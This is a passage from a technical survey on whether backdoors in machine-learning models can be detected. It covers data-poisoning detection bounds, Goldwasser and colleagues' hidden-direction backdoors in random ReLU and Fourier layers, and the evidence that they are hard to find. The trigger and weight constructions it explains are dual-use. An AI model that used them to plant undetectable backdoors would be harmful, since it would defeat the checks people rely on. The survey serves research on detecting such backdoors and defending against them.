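The proof resembles the birthday problem, the question of how many people it takes before two of them probably share a birthday. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from a billion values. The attacker secretly picks a million of those values at random and draws the poisoned examples only from them. As long as no value comes up twice, the poisoned examples look exactly like clean ones. With 100 training examples, repeats are so rare that every detector errs at least 49.5% of the time. With 1,000 examples, the guaranteed minimum error falls to about 18%.

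A tester that knew the million secret values would do far better. It could flag any dataset containing one of them and would be wrong about 5% of the time, even if the attacker poisoned only 5% of 100 examples.

For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector would need at least $10^{942}$ training examples for MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It would still need at least $10^{116}$ if the pictures were reduced to pure black and white. The bound is small enough to meet only for the smallest tabular datasets, such as the Iris dataset of flower measurements, where it is a few dozen examples.

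These figures count every possible arrangement of pixels as a potential training example, although almost all arrangements look like noise. The proof also requires clean data to be spread evenly over all of them, which real photographs are not. The attacker in the proof draws from an arbitrary set of examples, and the definition does not require the resulting model to respond to a trigger. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against every conceivable change to the data, but it does not show that realistic backdoors are undetectable. Pichler and colleagues note that detectors succeed in specific settings, and conclude that detection requires some assumption about the attacker or the data.

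### When universal detection is possible

Pichler and colleagues also prove that a universal detector exists when the alphabet is small enough. It compares how often each value occurs in the training data with how often it should occur under $Q_0$, and flags the data if the two sets of frequencies differ by too much. The error probability can be as low as $\alpha$ if

$$\alpha>2K\exp\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{K^2}\right).$$

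With $K=10$ possible values, 10% poisoning, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, about 27,000 training examples are enough for the positive guarantee. This requirement grows a little faster than $K^2$, while the impossibility bound grows only like $\sqrt K$, which leaves a wide range of dataset sizes that neither theorem covers. The Iris dataset falls in this range because a few dozen flowers would satisfy the impossibility bound, but the positive guarantee would need about $4\times10^{15}$.

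The two theorems carry over to tests on weights differently. In the impossibility proof, the tester sees the training data and knows $Q_0$ exactly. That tester could train the model and generate clean examples itself, so a tester with only the weights and some clean examples can do no better. An attacker who controls the training algorithm could still poison the data and train normally, so the impossibility also covers this stronger attacker.

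The positive result does not carry over to tests on weights, because its detector has to count training examples, and the weights may not preserve those counts. For example, a training algorithm that ignored its data would leave no trace of poisoning in the weights. Counting examples also does not help against an attacker who doesn't change the training data, such as one who plants a vector in a Gaussian first layer.

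| What the tester sees | Impossible for large alphabets? | Proven possible for small alphabets? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and extra clean examples | Yes | No |
| Training data and extra clean examples | Yes | Only under a further condition on learnability |
| Training data and the exact clean distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and both exact distributions | No, given enough examples | Yes, given enough examples |

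The further condition in the table is that a tester can learn to recognise data from other distributions using only clean examples. Pichler and colleagues show that when this condition holds, a tester with the training data and enough clean examples does nearly as well as one that knows both distributions.

### Why the two failures call for different remedies

When a detector fails because the tester knows too little about the attacker, more knowledge can fix it. Pichler and colleagues give an example with points in a plane, where the detector measures the data along a single direction. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of half the points and moves those points without changing their distribution along it. The detector misses the attack, although a classifier trained on the data learns a different boundary. Along the perpendicular direction, however, the clean and poisoned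 points are about seven standard deviations apart once the tester accounts for the labels. A tester who knew about this attack would check that direction and detect the attack immediately.

With the Gaussian first layer, the tester already knows the clean distribution exactly and the attacker's whole procedure except for $z$, so studying more attacks or more clean models would not help. The tester would need $z$ itself, an input that reveals $z$, or many layers from the same supplier. In the birthday-style proof of Pichler and colleagues, too, a tester that knew the attacker was picking a million values at random would still fail without knowing which ones.

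## Tests believed to be infeasible: hidden directions in random weights

In the two random-weight networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, an honest trainer fills the first layer with independent Gaussian draws and never changes it, so the tester knows the clean distribution exactly. The attacker hides a direction in that layer's weights. A tester with unlimited time could find it and would almost always be right about whether the network has a backdoor, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

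### A spike in a random ReLU network

The simpler network has a single hidden layer of $n$ neurons. Neuron $i$ multiplies each of the $d$ coordinates of the input $x$ by the matching entry of its weight vector $g_i$ and adds the products. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. The network averages these outputs and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The trainer uses the data only to choose $\tau$.

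An honest trainer draws every $g_i$ from $\mathcal N(0,I)$. The attacker picks a secret unit vector $v$ with only $k$ non-zero coordinates and draws every $g_i$ from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^\top)$, which has a spike in variance along $v$. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple $\lambda v$ to the input.

The extra variance raises a neuron's average output because ReLU discards negative values. If the neuron's total follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. For typical inputs of length 1, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and the average is close to 0.40, so a useful threshold must also be close to 0.40. Adding $\lambda v$ raises $\sigma^2$ to about $1+\lambda^2(1+\theta)$. With $\lambda=2$ and $\theta=0.5$, the average rises to 1.06 and the answer becomes "yes". The attacker can't use this trigger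 to turn a "yes" into a "no".

Most of that rise, however, comes from making the input longer, which doesn't require the secret. Adding a vector of length 2 in almost any other direction raises the average to about 0.89. An outsider could match the attacker's 1.06 by adding a vector of length 2.45, so knowing $v$ shortens the trigger only by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\theta}$. Goldwasser and colleagues offer this network as a demonstration of the general method and did not try to optimise it.

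The network is also a poor classifier. In *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, Van Harskamp (2025) trained it to decide whether points in a plane lay inside a circle. Even the clean version was right only 54.6% of the time. The trigger reduced the tampered version's accuracy from 52.8% to 45.3%, but random noise reduced it slightly further, to 43.4%. Van Harskamp did not try to detect the backdoor.

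### From a backdoor detector to a sparse PCA solver

Suppose someone had a fast test that detected this backdoor. They could use it to solve sparse PCA detection for $n$ Gaussian samples, as follows:

1. Build a network with $n$ neurons and use the samples as their weight vectors.
2. Choose $\tau$ from some training data, exactly as an honest trainer would.
3. Run the test on the network and report a spike if the test flags it.

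The finished network is a draw from the clean distribution if the samples have no spike, and from the tampered distribution if they have one. The new procedure therefore reports a spike exactly as often as the test flags a network of the corresponding kind, so it has the same advantage. The only extra work is choosing $\tau$, which is fast. So if no fast algorithm can solve sparse PCA detection, no fast test can detect the backdoor.

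For this network the argument also works in reverse, because the tester can read the weight vectors and pass them to any algorithm for sparse PCA detection. So the two problems are equally hard, and what statisticians have learned about one applies directly to the other.

### Three thresholds

Statisticians compare tests by the smallest spike strength $\theta$ each can reliably detect. The tests start from the sample covariance matrix, the $d\times d$ matrix whose $(i,j)$ entry is the average of weight $i$ times weight $j$ over all $n$ neurons. In a clean layer, the diagonal entries are near 1 and the others near 0, with random errors of about $1/\sqrt n$. If the non-zero coordinates of $v$ all have the same size, the spike changes each of the $k^2$ entries that involve only those coordinates by $\theta/k$. *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* (2013)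 compares this change with the random errors to explain why some fast methods work.

An exhaustive search takes every set of $k$ coordinates and finds the direction within it along which the weights vary most. It flags the layer if the largest of these variances is too high. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) proves that this works once $\theta$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. It also proves that no test, however slow, can lower this threshold by more than a constant factor when $v$ is sparse enough. But the search's running time grows exponentially with $k$.

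A much faster method, diagonal thresholding, checks only each coordinate's variance and flags the layer if any is too high. The spike raises $k$ of these variances by $\theta/k$ each, and the largest random error among the $d$ variances is around $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, so the method can detect the spike when $\theta$ exceeds roughly $k\sqrt{\log d/n}$. A third test ignores sparsity and computes the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the largest variance along any direction.

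For a layer with $d=10{,}000$ inputs, $n=10{,}000$ neurons and a spike on $k=20$ coordinates, the thresholds are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Test | Detects a spike from about | In the example | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.14 | Exponential in $k$ |
| Diagonal thresholding | $k\sqrt{\log d/n}$ | 0.61 | Fast |
| Largest eigenvalue | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 1 | Fast |

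Below 0.14, even exhaustive search is unreliable. In the hard band, between 0.14 and 0.61, exhaustive search would succeed but diagonal thresholding fails. Nobody could run the exhaustive search, because it would have to check about $4\times10^{61}$ sets of 20 coordinates. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (2019) calls this kind of regime "possible but hard".

The upper edge of the band depends on which fast method the tester uses. Covariance thresholding sets the small entries of the matrix to zero before looking for a large eigenvalue. According to *Sparse PCA* (2020), this replaces $\log d$ in the second formula with $\log(d/k^2)$, which lowers the threshold in the example from 0.61 to 0.36.

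The same paper describes algorithms that run in time $d^{O(t)}$ and can find spikes weaker by a factor of $\sqrt t$ than diagonal thresholding can. In the example, $t=4$ gives a threshold of 0.30, and $t=20$ gives 0.14, the same as exhaustive search. The time needed to detect a spike therefore rises gradually as the spike gets weaker.

These figures are rough because constants matter at this size. The proof for exhaustive search in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* has a constant of 15. At a 5% error rate, that constant would put the guaranteed threshold at about 2.3, but the theorem covers only spikes weaker than 1.

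Within the hard band, a test that sums the squares of all the weights still has an advantage of about 0.04 at $\theta=0.14$ and 0.17 at $\theta=0.61$, so "hard" means only that no known fast test is reliable.

### How strong the spike can be

Goldwasser and colleagues state their guarantee for spike strengths up to a constant, with $k$ at most about $\sqrt d$ and the number of neurons proportional to $d$. This range is wider than the proof they rely on supports. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) proves that spikes are hard to detect if it is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of vertices added to a random graph. The proof covers only spike strengths up to about $k/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example this limit is 0.2, and it tends to zero in larger networks if $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

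If $\theta$ stayed at 0.5 while $d$ and $n$ grew together, diagonal thresholding would eventually detect the spike for any such $k$. Even the sum of squares would keep an advantage of about 0.14, however large the network became. The attacker therefore has to weaken the spike as the network grows.

A weaker spike needs a longer trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' analysis requires $\lambda$, the trigger's length relative to the input, to be greater than $1/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the spike's strength. At $\theta=0.2$, the attacker would have to add a vector more than five times as long as the input.

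### Why the largest eigenvalue misses a weak spike

A spike is a direction with extra variance, so the largest eigenvalue seems a natural thing to check, and a computer can find it quickly even for large matrices. But a clean layer also has directions along which its weights happen to vary a lot. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the layer has only $n$ weight vectors, so the measured variance differs from 1 by chance. The largest eigenvalue is the highest measured variance over all directions in $d$ dimensions, so it picks out the direction where chance has raised the variance most.

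The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, describes how far this effect goes. When $d$ and $n$ are both large, the eigenvalues of a clean layer's sample covariance matrix fill the interval

$$\left[\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,\ \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\right].$$

With 100 times as many neurons as inputs, the eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21, all fairly close to the true value of 1. With equal numbers of neurons and inputs, they range from 0 to 4.

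Adding a spike of strength 0.5 to the layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons raises the variance of the weights along $v$ to about 1.5. That doesn't stand out, because random errors alone produce variances of up to 4 in other directions. The largest eigenvalue stays at about 4, and its eigenvector is almost perpendicular to $v$, so it doesn't help the tester find $v$ either.

The largest eigenvalue leaves the interval only when $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$. It then moves to about

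$$(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{d}{n\theta}\right).$$

In the example this equals 4 at $\theta=1$, the edge of the interval, and rises to 4.17 at $\theta=1.5$ and 4.5 at $\theta=2$. Mathematicians call this change the BBP transition. Brennan and Bresler note that, because of it, ordinary PCA does not reliably estimate a spike's direction in high dimensions.

More neurons make this test more sensitive. With 40,000 neurons and the same 10,000 inputs, it would detect spikes of strength about 0.5 or more. Methods that exploit sparsity need fewer neurons. According to *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013), ordinary PCA needs a number of samples comparable to $d$, whereas diagonal thresholding needs about $k^2\log d$. For a spike of strength 1 on 20 of 10,000 coordinates, ordinary PCA would need about 10,000 neurons and diagonal thresholding about 3,700.

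### Periodic weights in a random Fourier network

The second network uses random Fourier features, an established way of approximating slower learning methods that compare every pair of training examples. Each neuron computes a cosine, and the network's answer is the sign of a weighted sum:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr).$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then learns the weights $w_i$ from the data by any standard method for linear classifiers.

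The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and draws the $g_i$ so that every $g_i\cdot s$ is very close to a half-integer, such as $-\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac32$. Adding $s$ to the input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-periods, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum, and so changes the answer, for every input that isn't too close to the boundary between the two answers. Unlike the spike, this trigger can change the answer in both directions.

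The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a small change to this construction that has the opposite effect. In their version, every $g_i\cdot s$ is close to a whole number, so adding $s$ to an input barely changes any cosine. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for two very different inputs.

The problem behind this backdoor is continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). A solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$ in which $y$ is a Gaussian vector and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. It has to decide whether the $z$ are uniformly random or follow the rule

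$$z=\gamma\,(y\cdot u)+e \pmod 1,$$

where $u$ is a secret unit vector, $\gamma$ sets how rapidly the pattern repeats and $e$ is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\beta$. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The backdoor uses a variant called homogeneous CLWE, in which every sample has a $z$ close to the same value, here $\tfrac12$, and the solver sees only the vectors $y$. The attacker's secret is $s=\gamma u$.

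These vectors form thin parallel layers perpendicular to $u$, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are about $1/\gamma$ apart and $\beta/\gamma$ thick (*CLUE-MARK*, 2024). For a pattern involving 100 coordinates, with $\gamma=20$ and $\beta=0.01$, the layers are 0.05 apart and about 0.0005 thick, and around 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre.

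With so many layers, the overall spread along $u$ is almost exactly the same as in a clean network. The covariance matrix is effectively the identity, with no spike, so the tests in the previous sections detect nothing.

### Testing when the direction is known

A tester who knows the secret can reduce both problems to one dimension. For the spike, the tester runs the variance test described earlier, with 10,000 projected values instead of 100. In a clean layer, the sample variance centres on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.014. Even a spike of strength 0.14, at the bottom of the hard band, shifts that centre by ten standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between the two centres would misclassify fewer than one layer in 100,000.

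For the periodic weights, the tester computes the fractional part of $g_i\cdot s$ for a few neurons. In a clean network, these values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so each has a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of $\tfrac12$. In a tampered network with $\beta=0.01$, nearly all of them are in this range. The chance that ten neurons in a clean network all have values in this range is one in ten billion.

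The two problems differ greatly when the tester knows the direction only approximately. A rough guess at $v$ still captures some of the spike's extra variance, so the tester can improve the guess by adjusting it to increase that variance. With the periodic weights, a direction just 2 degrees from $u$ blurs the layers together, and the density of the fractional parts differs from uniform by only about 0.01%. A tester who starts from a poor guess therefore gets almost no indication of which way to move.

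### How the two guarantees compare

The reduction for the Fourier network is the same as the one for the ReLU network, except that it uses Gaussian pancakes instead of spiked samples. Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast CLWE solver would let a quantum computer solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) later gave a reduction that does not need a quantum computer.

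This guarantee is stronger than the one for the spike because every fast test's advantage is negligible, not just tending to zero. The attacker also doesn't have to weaken the backdoor to hide it, since any trigger that satisfies the theorem reverses the answer completely.

Detection is still possible in principle. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes a test for CLWE that fits a polynomial of degree proportional to $\gamma^2$ and runs in time $d^{O(\gamma^2)}$. The theorem that Goldwasser and colleagues use requires $\gamma$ to be at least $2\sqrt d$, so this test takes exponential time. With $\gamma=20$, the degree would be in the hundreds if the constant were near 1.

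The attacker usually wants a trigger that changes only a few coordinates, which weakens the guarantee at realistic sizes. Goldwasser and colleagues hide the pattern in a small, random subset of the coordinates and fill the rest with ordinary Gaussian values. They prove that this is still hard to detect with another reduction, which pads samples in, for example, 100 dimensions with random values to get 10,000 dimensions. A network with 10,000 inputs and a trigger on 100 of them is only guaranteed to be as hard to test as a 100-dimensional problem. This makes no difference asymptotically if the trigger size grows as a fixed power of the input size (here, the square root), but the theorem doesn't specify how long a 100-dimensional problem would take to solve.

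### Implementations of the Fourier backdoor

Van Harskamp also built the Fourier network and tested it on the same points-and-circle task. The clean version was 99.4% accurate and the tampered version 99.3%. The trigger reduced the tampered version's accuracy to 6.6%, while random noise reduced it to about 50%.

We would expect the same result with random noise from an honest network. The cosines change completely over short distances, so a large random change to the input makes the answer little better than a coin toss. The key lets the attacker control the answer, which random noise can't do. However, a tester could detect a backdoor in a two-dimensional network like this one by trying every direction in the plane, so the experiment provides no evidence about detectability.

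Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested for detectability by comparing the weights and behaviour of clean and tampered networks while varying the fraction of coordinates that the secret used. They found no evidence of a detectable difference. This is a useful check that ordinary numerical software can reproduce the construction without leaving obvious traces. It provides little evidence that detection is hard, because general-purpose statistical tests would probably miss a pattern that is visible only along one unknown direction. They did not attempt to reproduce the lattice reduction that the guarantee depends on.

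They also describe the tampered weights as "statistically indistinguishable" from clean ones, but that is too strong. A tester with unlimited time could try a fine grid of directions, find the layers and almost always be right. The total variation distance between the clean and tampered distributions is therefore close to 1, and the attacker is protected only because the search takes too much computation.

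### What these networks lack

Both networks have a single hidden layer whose weights stay random, whereas training an ordinary network adjusts the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their construction a proof of concept, and leave open whether a similar backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training.

If the attacker tampers only with the starting weights and then trains every layer honestly, the backdoor would remain undetectable but might stop working. Someone with a test for the finished network could tell whether Gaussian samples have a hidden direction by taking them as starting weights, training the network and running the test. The reduction works as before, whatever the training does. But each training step changes the weights, and the proof does not guarantee that the trigger will still have any effect at the end.

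An attacker could avoid this problem by changing the weights after training, but the reduction no longer works in the same way. Its first step uses Gaussian samples as the network's weights, which is possible only because the honest algorithm draws its weights from the same Gaussian distribution. The distribution of honestly trained weights is unknown. To prove that such a backdoor is undetectable, someone would need a fast way to turn samples without a spike into networks distributed like honestly trained ones, and samples with a spike into networks distributed like the attacker's.

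## The evidence that finding hidden directions is hard

Nobody has proved that sparse PCA detection or CLWE is hard, so the white-box guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues depend on the strength of the evidence for those two assumptions. For the spike in the ReLU network, the evidence is reductions from a problem about random graphs and proofs that certain kinds of algorithm fail. For the periodic weights in the Fourier network, the evidence comes from lattice problems.

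### Cliques hidden in random graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. In a random graph with $N$ vertices, each pair is joined independently with probability $1/2$. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined. In the planted clique problem, the tester receives either a random graph or a random graph in which someone has picked $K$ vertices at random and joined every pair of them, and must decide which.

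Random graphs contain cliques by chance, but only small ones. The largest has about $2\log_2 N$ vertices when $N$ is very large, and about 21 when $N$ is 10,000. A clique of 30 in a graph of that size would almost certainly have been planted. To find it, the tester could check every set of 22 vertices, but there are about $10^{67}$ of them. In general, a search like this takes $N^{O(\log N)}$ steps, a quasi-polynomial running time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^N$.

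Fast algorithms need larger cliques. The simplest one counts edges. Planting a clique adds about $K^2/4$ edges, while the number of edges in a random graph has a standard deviation of about $0.35N$. With 10,000 vertices, a clique of 100 shifts the count by 0.7 standard deviations, and a clique of 30 shifts it by only 0.06. Other methods are much more reliable, but every known polynomial-time algorithm needs $K$ to be at least a constant times $\sqrt N$. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm works when $K$ is below $N^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

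Researchers are still lowering the constant in front of $\sqrt N$. An algorithm from 2015 finds cliques of about $0.61\sqrt N$ vertices in little more than $N^2$ steps. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds cliques of $0.33\sqrt N$ vertices in about the time it takes to multiply two $N\times N$ matrices. It also reduces the running time for cliques of $0.076\sqrt N$ vertices from about $N^5$ to $N^{4.2}$.

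These improvements are consistent with the conjecture, and an older trick helps explain why. An algorithm can guess one vertex of the clique and delete every vertex that has no edge to it. If the guess is right, the graph shrinks by half but the clique survives, so the ratio of $K$ to $\sqrt N$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A fixed number of correct guesses improves the constant while keeping the running time polynomial. Finding cliques of $N^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ vertices requires a number of guesses that grows with $\log N$, which makes the running time quasi-polynomial again.

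Cryptographers have found planted clique harder to use than lattice problems. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) build public-key encryption from it in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, but they also need a second assumption, about noisy linear equations. Their version of the conjecture covers algorithms that run in somewhat more than polynomial time, and bounds their advantage only by one third. A negligible bound is impossible for $K=N^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, because counting edges achieves an advantage of about $0.28K^2/N$, which shrinks only as a power of $N$.

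### Turning a graph into samples

In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet showed how to use a fast test for hidden sparse directions to detect planted cliques. Their reduction turns a graph into a set of samples:

1. Put some of the vertices in a "left" group and some of the others in a "right" group at random, and keep only the edges between the groups.
2. For each right vertex, write a list with one entry per left vertex, which is $+1$ if the two have an edge and $-1$ if they don't. Add random entries if the samples need more coordinates.
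3. Toss a coin for each list and reverse all its signs if the coin lands heads.

Each list is one sample. If the graph has no planted clique, every entry is an independent coin toss, and the samples have variance 1 in every direction. If the graph has a planted clique, each right vertex in the clique is connected to every left vertex in the clique, so its list has the same sign in all the positions for those left vertices.

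Now take a direction $v$ spread equally over $k$ of those positions. A list from the clique has a squared projection onto $v$ of exactly $k$, whereas other lists average 1. In a graph with $M$ vertices, a fraction $K/M$ of the lists come from the clique, so the variance along $v$ is

$$1+\frac{(k-1)K}{M}.$$

A clique of 100 in a graph of 20,000 vertices therefore gives a spike of strength 0.1 on 20 coordinates.

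These samples are not Gaussian, since every entry is $+1$ or $-1$. The spike also comes from a few extreme samples, whereas a Gaussian spike slightly widens the spread of all the samples. The theorem therefore applies to tests that must work for a broad class of distributions, including both Gaussian samples and these lists of signs. It leaves open whether a fast test could work for Gaussian samples alone, which would be enough to test the random ReLU network. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Berthet and Rigollet for the hardness of sparse PCA, but the Goldwasser backdoor needs a reduction that produces Gaussian samples.

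*Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) used a weaker assumption, that finding the whole clique is hard, to show that estimating the hidden direction is hard. According to Ghosal and colleagues, Hirahara and Shimizu have since proved that detecting a planted clique is as hard as finding it, so the two assumptions are equivalent.

### Why the samples must have the right distribution

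A test's error rates apply only to the distributions it was designed for. On inputs from other distributions, it may flag everything, flag nothing or crash. A reduction from planted clique to spike detection therefore has to turn a random graph into samples distributed almost like clean ones, and a graph with a planted clique into samples distributed almost like spiked ones.

Small discrepancies between a reduction's output and its target do little harm. Brennan and Bresler use a lemma that adds the total variation distances between the two in the clean and planted cases. If the total is $\delta$, the combined rate of false positives and misses rises by at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, a test with a 5% rate of each error would still detect planted cliques with a combined error rate of at most 11%. But lists of signs have a total variation distance of 1 from Gaussian samples, so the lemma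 gives no useful bound for them.

### Reaching the Gaussian distribution

*Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) gave a reduction to the exact Gaussian problem, but for very sparse spikes the reduction covers only spike strengths up to about $k^2/n$. The best fast algorithms start to work near $k/\sqrt n$. In the example with 10,000 neurons and a spike on 20 coordinates, these two strengths are 0.04 and 0.2, ignoring logarithmic factors.

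Brennan and Bresler identified the reason for the loss. A graph can be written as a matrix in which each row and each column stands for a vertex, and the entries record the edges. A clique affects a few rows and a few columns. A sparse spike also affects only a few coordinates, but it widens the spread of every sample. Turning rows of the graph into samples therefore destroys part of the clique's structure. The graph's matrix looks much more like the samples' covariance matrix, where the spike raises a small block of entries. Brennan and Bresler therefore construct the covariance matrix first:

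1. Make several noisy copies of the graph, with the clique in the same place but independent randomness elsewhere.
2. Replace the edges and non-edges with Gaussian numbers.
3. Combine the copies into a matrix distributed like the sample covariance matrix of $n$ samples.
4. Recover samples from that matrix by taking its square root and applying a random rotation, then add ordinary Gaussian coordinates to reach $d$ dimensions.

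The second step has to work without knowing where the clique is. In a simplified version, the reduction replaces each edge with a draw from a Gaussian with a small positive mean $\mu$, and each non-edge with a draw from a second distribution, chosen so that an equal mixture of the two is a Gaussian with mean 0. The results have mean 0 outside the clique, where edges and non-edges are equally common, and mean $\mu$ inside it, where every pair has an edge. This works only approximately, because the second distribution would need a slightly negative density far from zero.

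The resulting bound matches the best fast algorithms, up to logarithmic factors, for $k$ up to about $n^{1/6}$. If the planted clique conjecture held only for cliques of size up to $N^\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ below one half, the bound would still match for $k$ up to $n^{\alpha/3}$. A substantially better algorithm for very sparse spikes would therefore give a fast way to detect cliques far smaller than $\sqrt N$.

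For $k$ between $n^{1/6}$ and $\sqrt n$, Brennan and Bresler give another reduction, whose output has a spike that varies slightly at random in its strength and number of coordinates. This randomness makes little difference for backdoors, because the attacker chooses the tampered distribution and could vary the spike in the same way.

### What the reductions leave uncovered

The reductions provide very little evidence about a layer with 10,000 neurons. The reduction through the covariance matrix needs roughly $N^3$ samples for a graph with $N$ vertices, so 10,000 neurons correspond to a graph with only about 22 vertices. Random graphs that small often contain a clique of six by chance, and $\sqrt{22}$ is less than five, so there is no range of clique sizes for which detection is conjectured to be hard.

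The reduction for larger $k$ needs fewer neurons per vertex, so 10,000 neurons correspond to about 7,000 vertices. But for a spike on 20 coordinates, its logarithmic factor lowers the limit on $\theta$ from 0.2 to less than 0.06, and even exhaustive search fails below about 0.14. Ignoring constants, the proof therefore covers only spikes that no test could reliably detect. The reductions are evidence about how the difficulty grows with layer size, but they don't guarantee that any layer of this size is hard to test.

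Another gap in the evidence depends on how the number of neurons $n$ compares with the number of inputs $d$. *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2025) reports that reductions from planted clique cover the whole hard band when $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, or at least as fast as $d^3$. For growth rates between these, the reductions cover the band only for $k$ up to about $n^{1/6}$.

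Bresler and Harbuzova also gave the first reduction from sparse PCA to the spiked Wigner problem, in which a sparse direction is hidden in a single symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian noise. Together with earlier reductions in the other direction, this shows that the two problems are equally hard when $n$ grows faster than $d^3$. No such equivalence is known between sparse PCA and planted clique, so a fast algorithm for planted clique might not help detect the backdoor.

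Papers on backdoors sometimes assume more than the reductions prove. For example, Choudhary and colleagues assume that detection is hard for $k$ up to $\sqrt d$ whenever $\theta$ is much smaller than $k\sqrt{\log d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of weight vectors. This cannot hold at $k=\sqrt d$, because it would include spikes of strength $2\sqrt{d/n}$, which a tester can detect from the largest eigenvalue. The assumption is more plausible when $k$ is a smaller power of $d$.

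### Lower bounds for particular kinds of algorithm

Researchers have also proved, without assuming any conjecture, that several broad kinds of algorithm can't solve these problems.

A statistical query algorithm chooses functions of a sample and receives only the average of each function, not the individual samples. Each average may be wrong by up to a set tolerance. Many ordinary tests work this way, including diagonal thresholding, which needs only the average square of each coordinate. Brennan and Bresler cite proofs that such algorithms can't detect cliques much smaller than $\sqrt N$, as well as lower bounds for sparse PCA.

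Sum-of-squares algorithms, which have nothing to do with adding up squared weights, replace the search for a clique with an easier problem. They look for a table of numbers that could pass for the averages of products of up to $r$ variables describing a clique, which takes time $N^{O(r)}$. According to Kunisky and Mao, the best lower bound shows that these algorithms fail for cliques of up to

$$N^{1/2-c\sqrt{r/\log N}}$$

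vertices, where $c$ is a constant. This approaches $\sqrt N$ very slowly. If $c$ were 1 and $r$ were 4, the bound would exceed a single vertex only for graphs with more than nine million vertices. For sparse PCA, researchers had proved a bound for $r=4$ by 2015. A general bound for the spiked Wigner problem followed in 2017, and Bresler and Harbuzova note that its counterpart for Gaussian samples took another five years.

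A low-degree test computes a polynomial in the entries of the data and flags the data if the result is too large. The polynomial's degree is the largest number of entries it multiplies together, so counting the edges in a graph has degree 1 and counting the triangles has degree 3.

A short calculation shows why low-degree tests stop working near $\sqrt N$. Score each edge as $+1$ and each non-edge as $-1$. Choose a pattern with $v$ vertices, such as a triangle, multiply the scores along its edges everywhere it could fit in the graph, and add up the products. There are roughly $N^v$ places, and in a clean graph the products average zero, so the total has a standard deviation of about $N^{v/2}$. With a planted clique, about $K^v$ of the places lie entirely inside it, and the product there is always 1. Planting therefore shifts the total by about

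$$\frac{K^v}{N^{v/2}}=\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt N}\right)^v$$

standard deviations. When $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt N$, every pattern gives a weak signal, and larger patterns give weaker ones.

Kunisky and Mao's algorithms exploit the boundary case $K=\lambda\sqrt N$, where $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. A single pattern with $v$ vertices gives a signal of only $\lambda^v$, but the number of different patterns grows like $c^v$ for some constant $c$, so combining them all works if $\lambda$ exceeds $1/\sqrt c$. For patterns without loops, $c$ is about 2.72, which gives the limit of 0.61. A richer family of patterns lowers the limit to 0.33.

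These calculations are useful because, for many natural problems, polynomials of degree $D$ seem to be as powerful as any algorithm that runs in time roughly $n^D$. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* describes this rule of thumb as the method's key assumption. If it holds for planted clique and sparse PCA, the failure of low-degree tests means that all fast tests fail. But the rule is a conjecture with known exceptions.

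Bresler and Harbuzova point out that each restricted kind of algorithm fails on some problem that other methods solve easily. Researchers must also reanalyse every problem whenever a new kind of algorithm becomes important. A reduction avoids this weakness because it also applies to algorithms nobody has invented yet. But the lower bounds for restricted algorithms would hold even if someone found a fast algorithm for planted clique.

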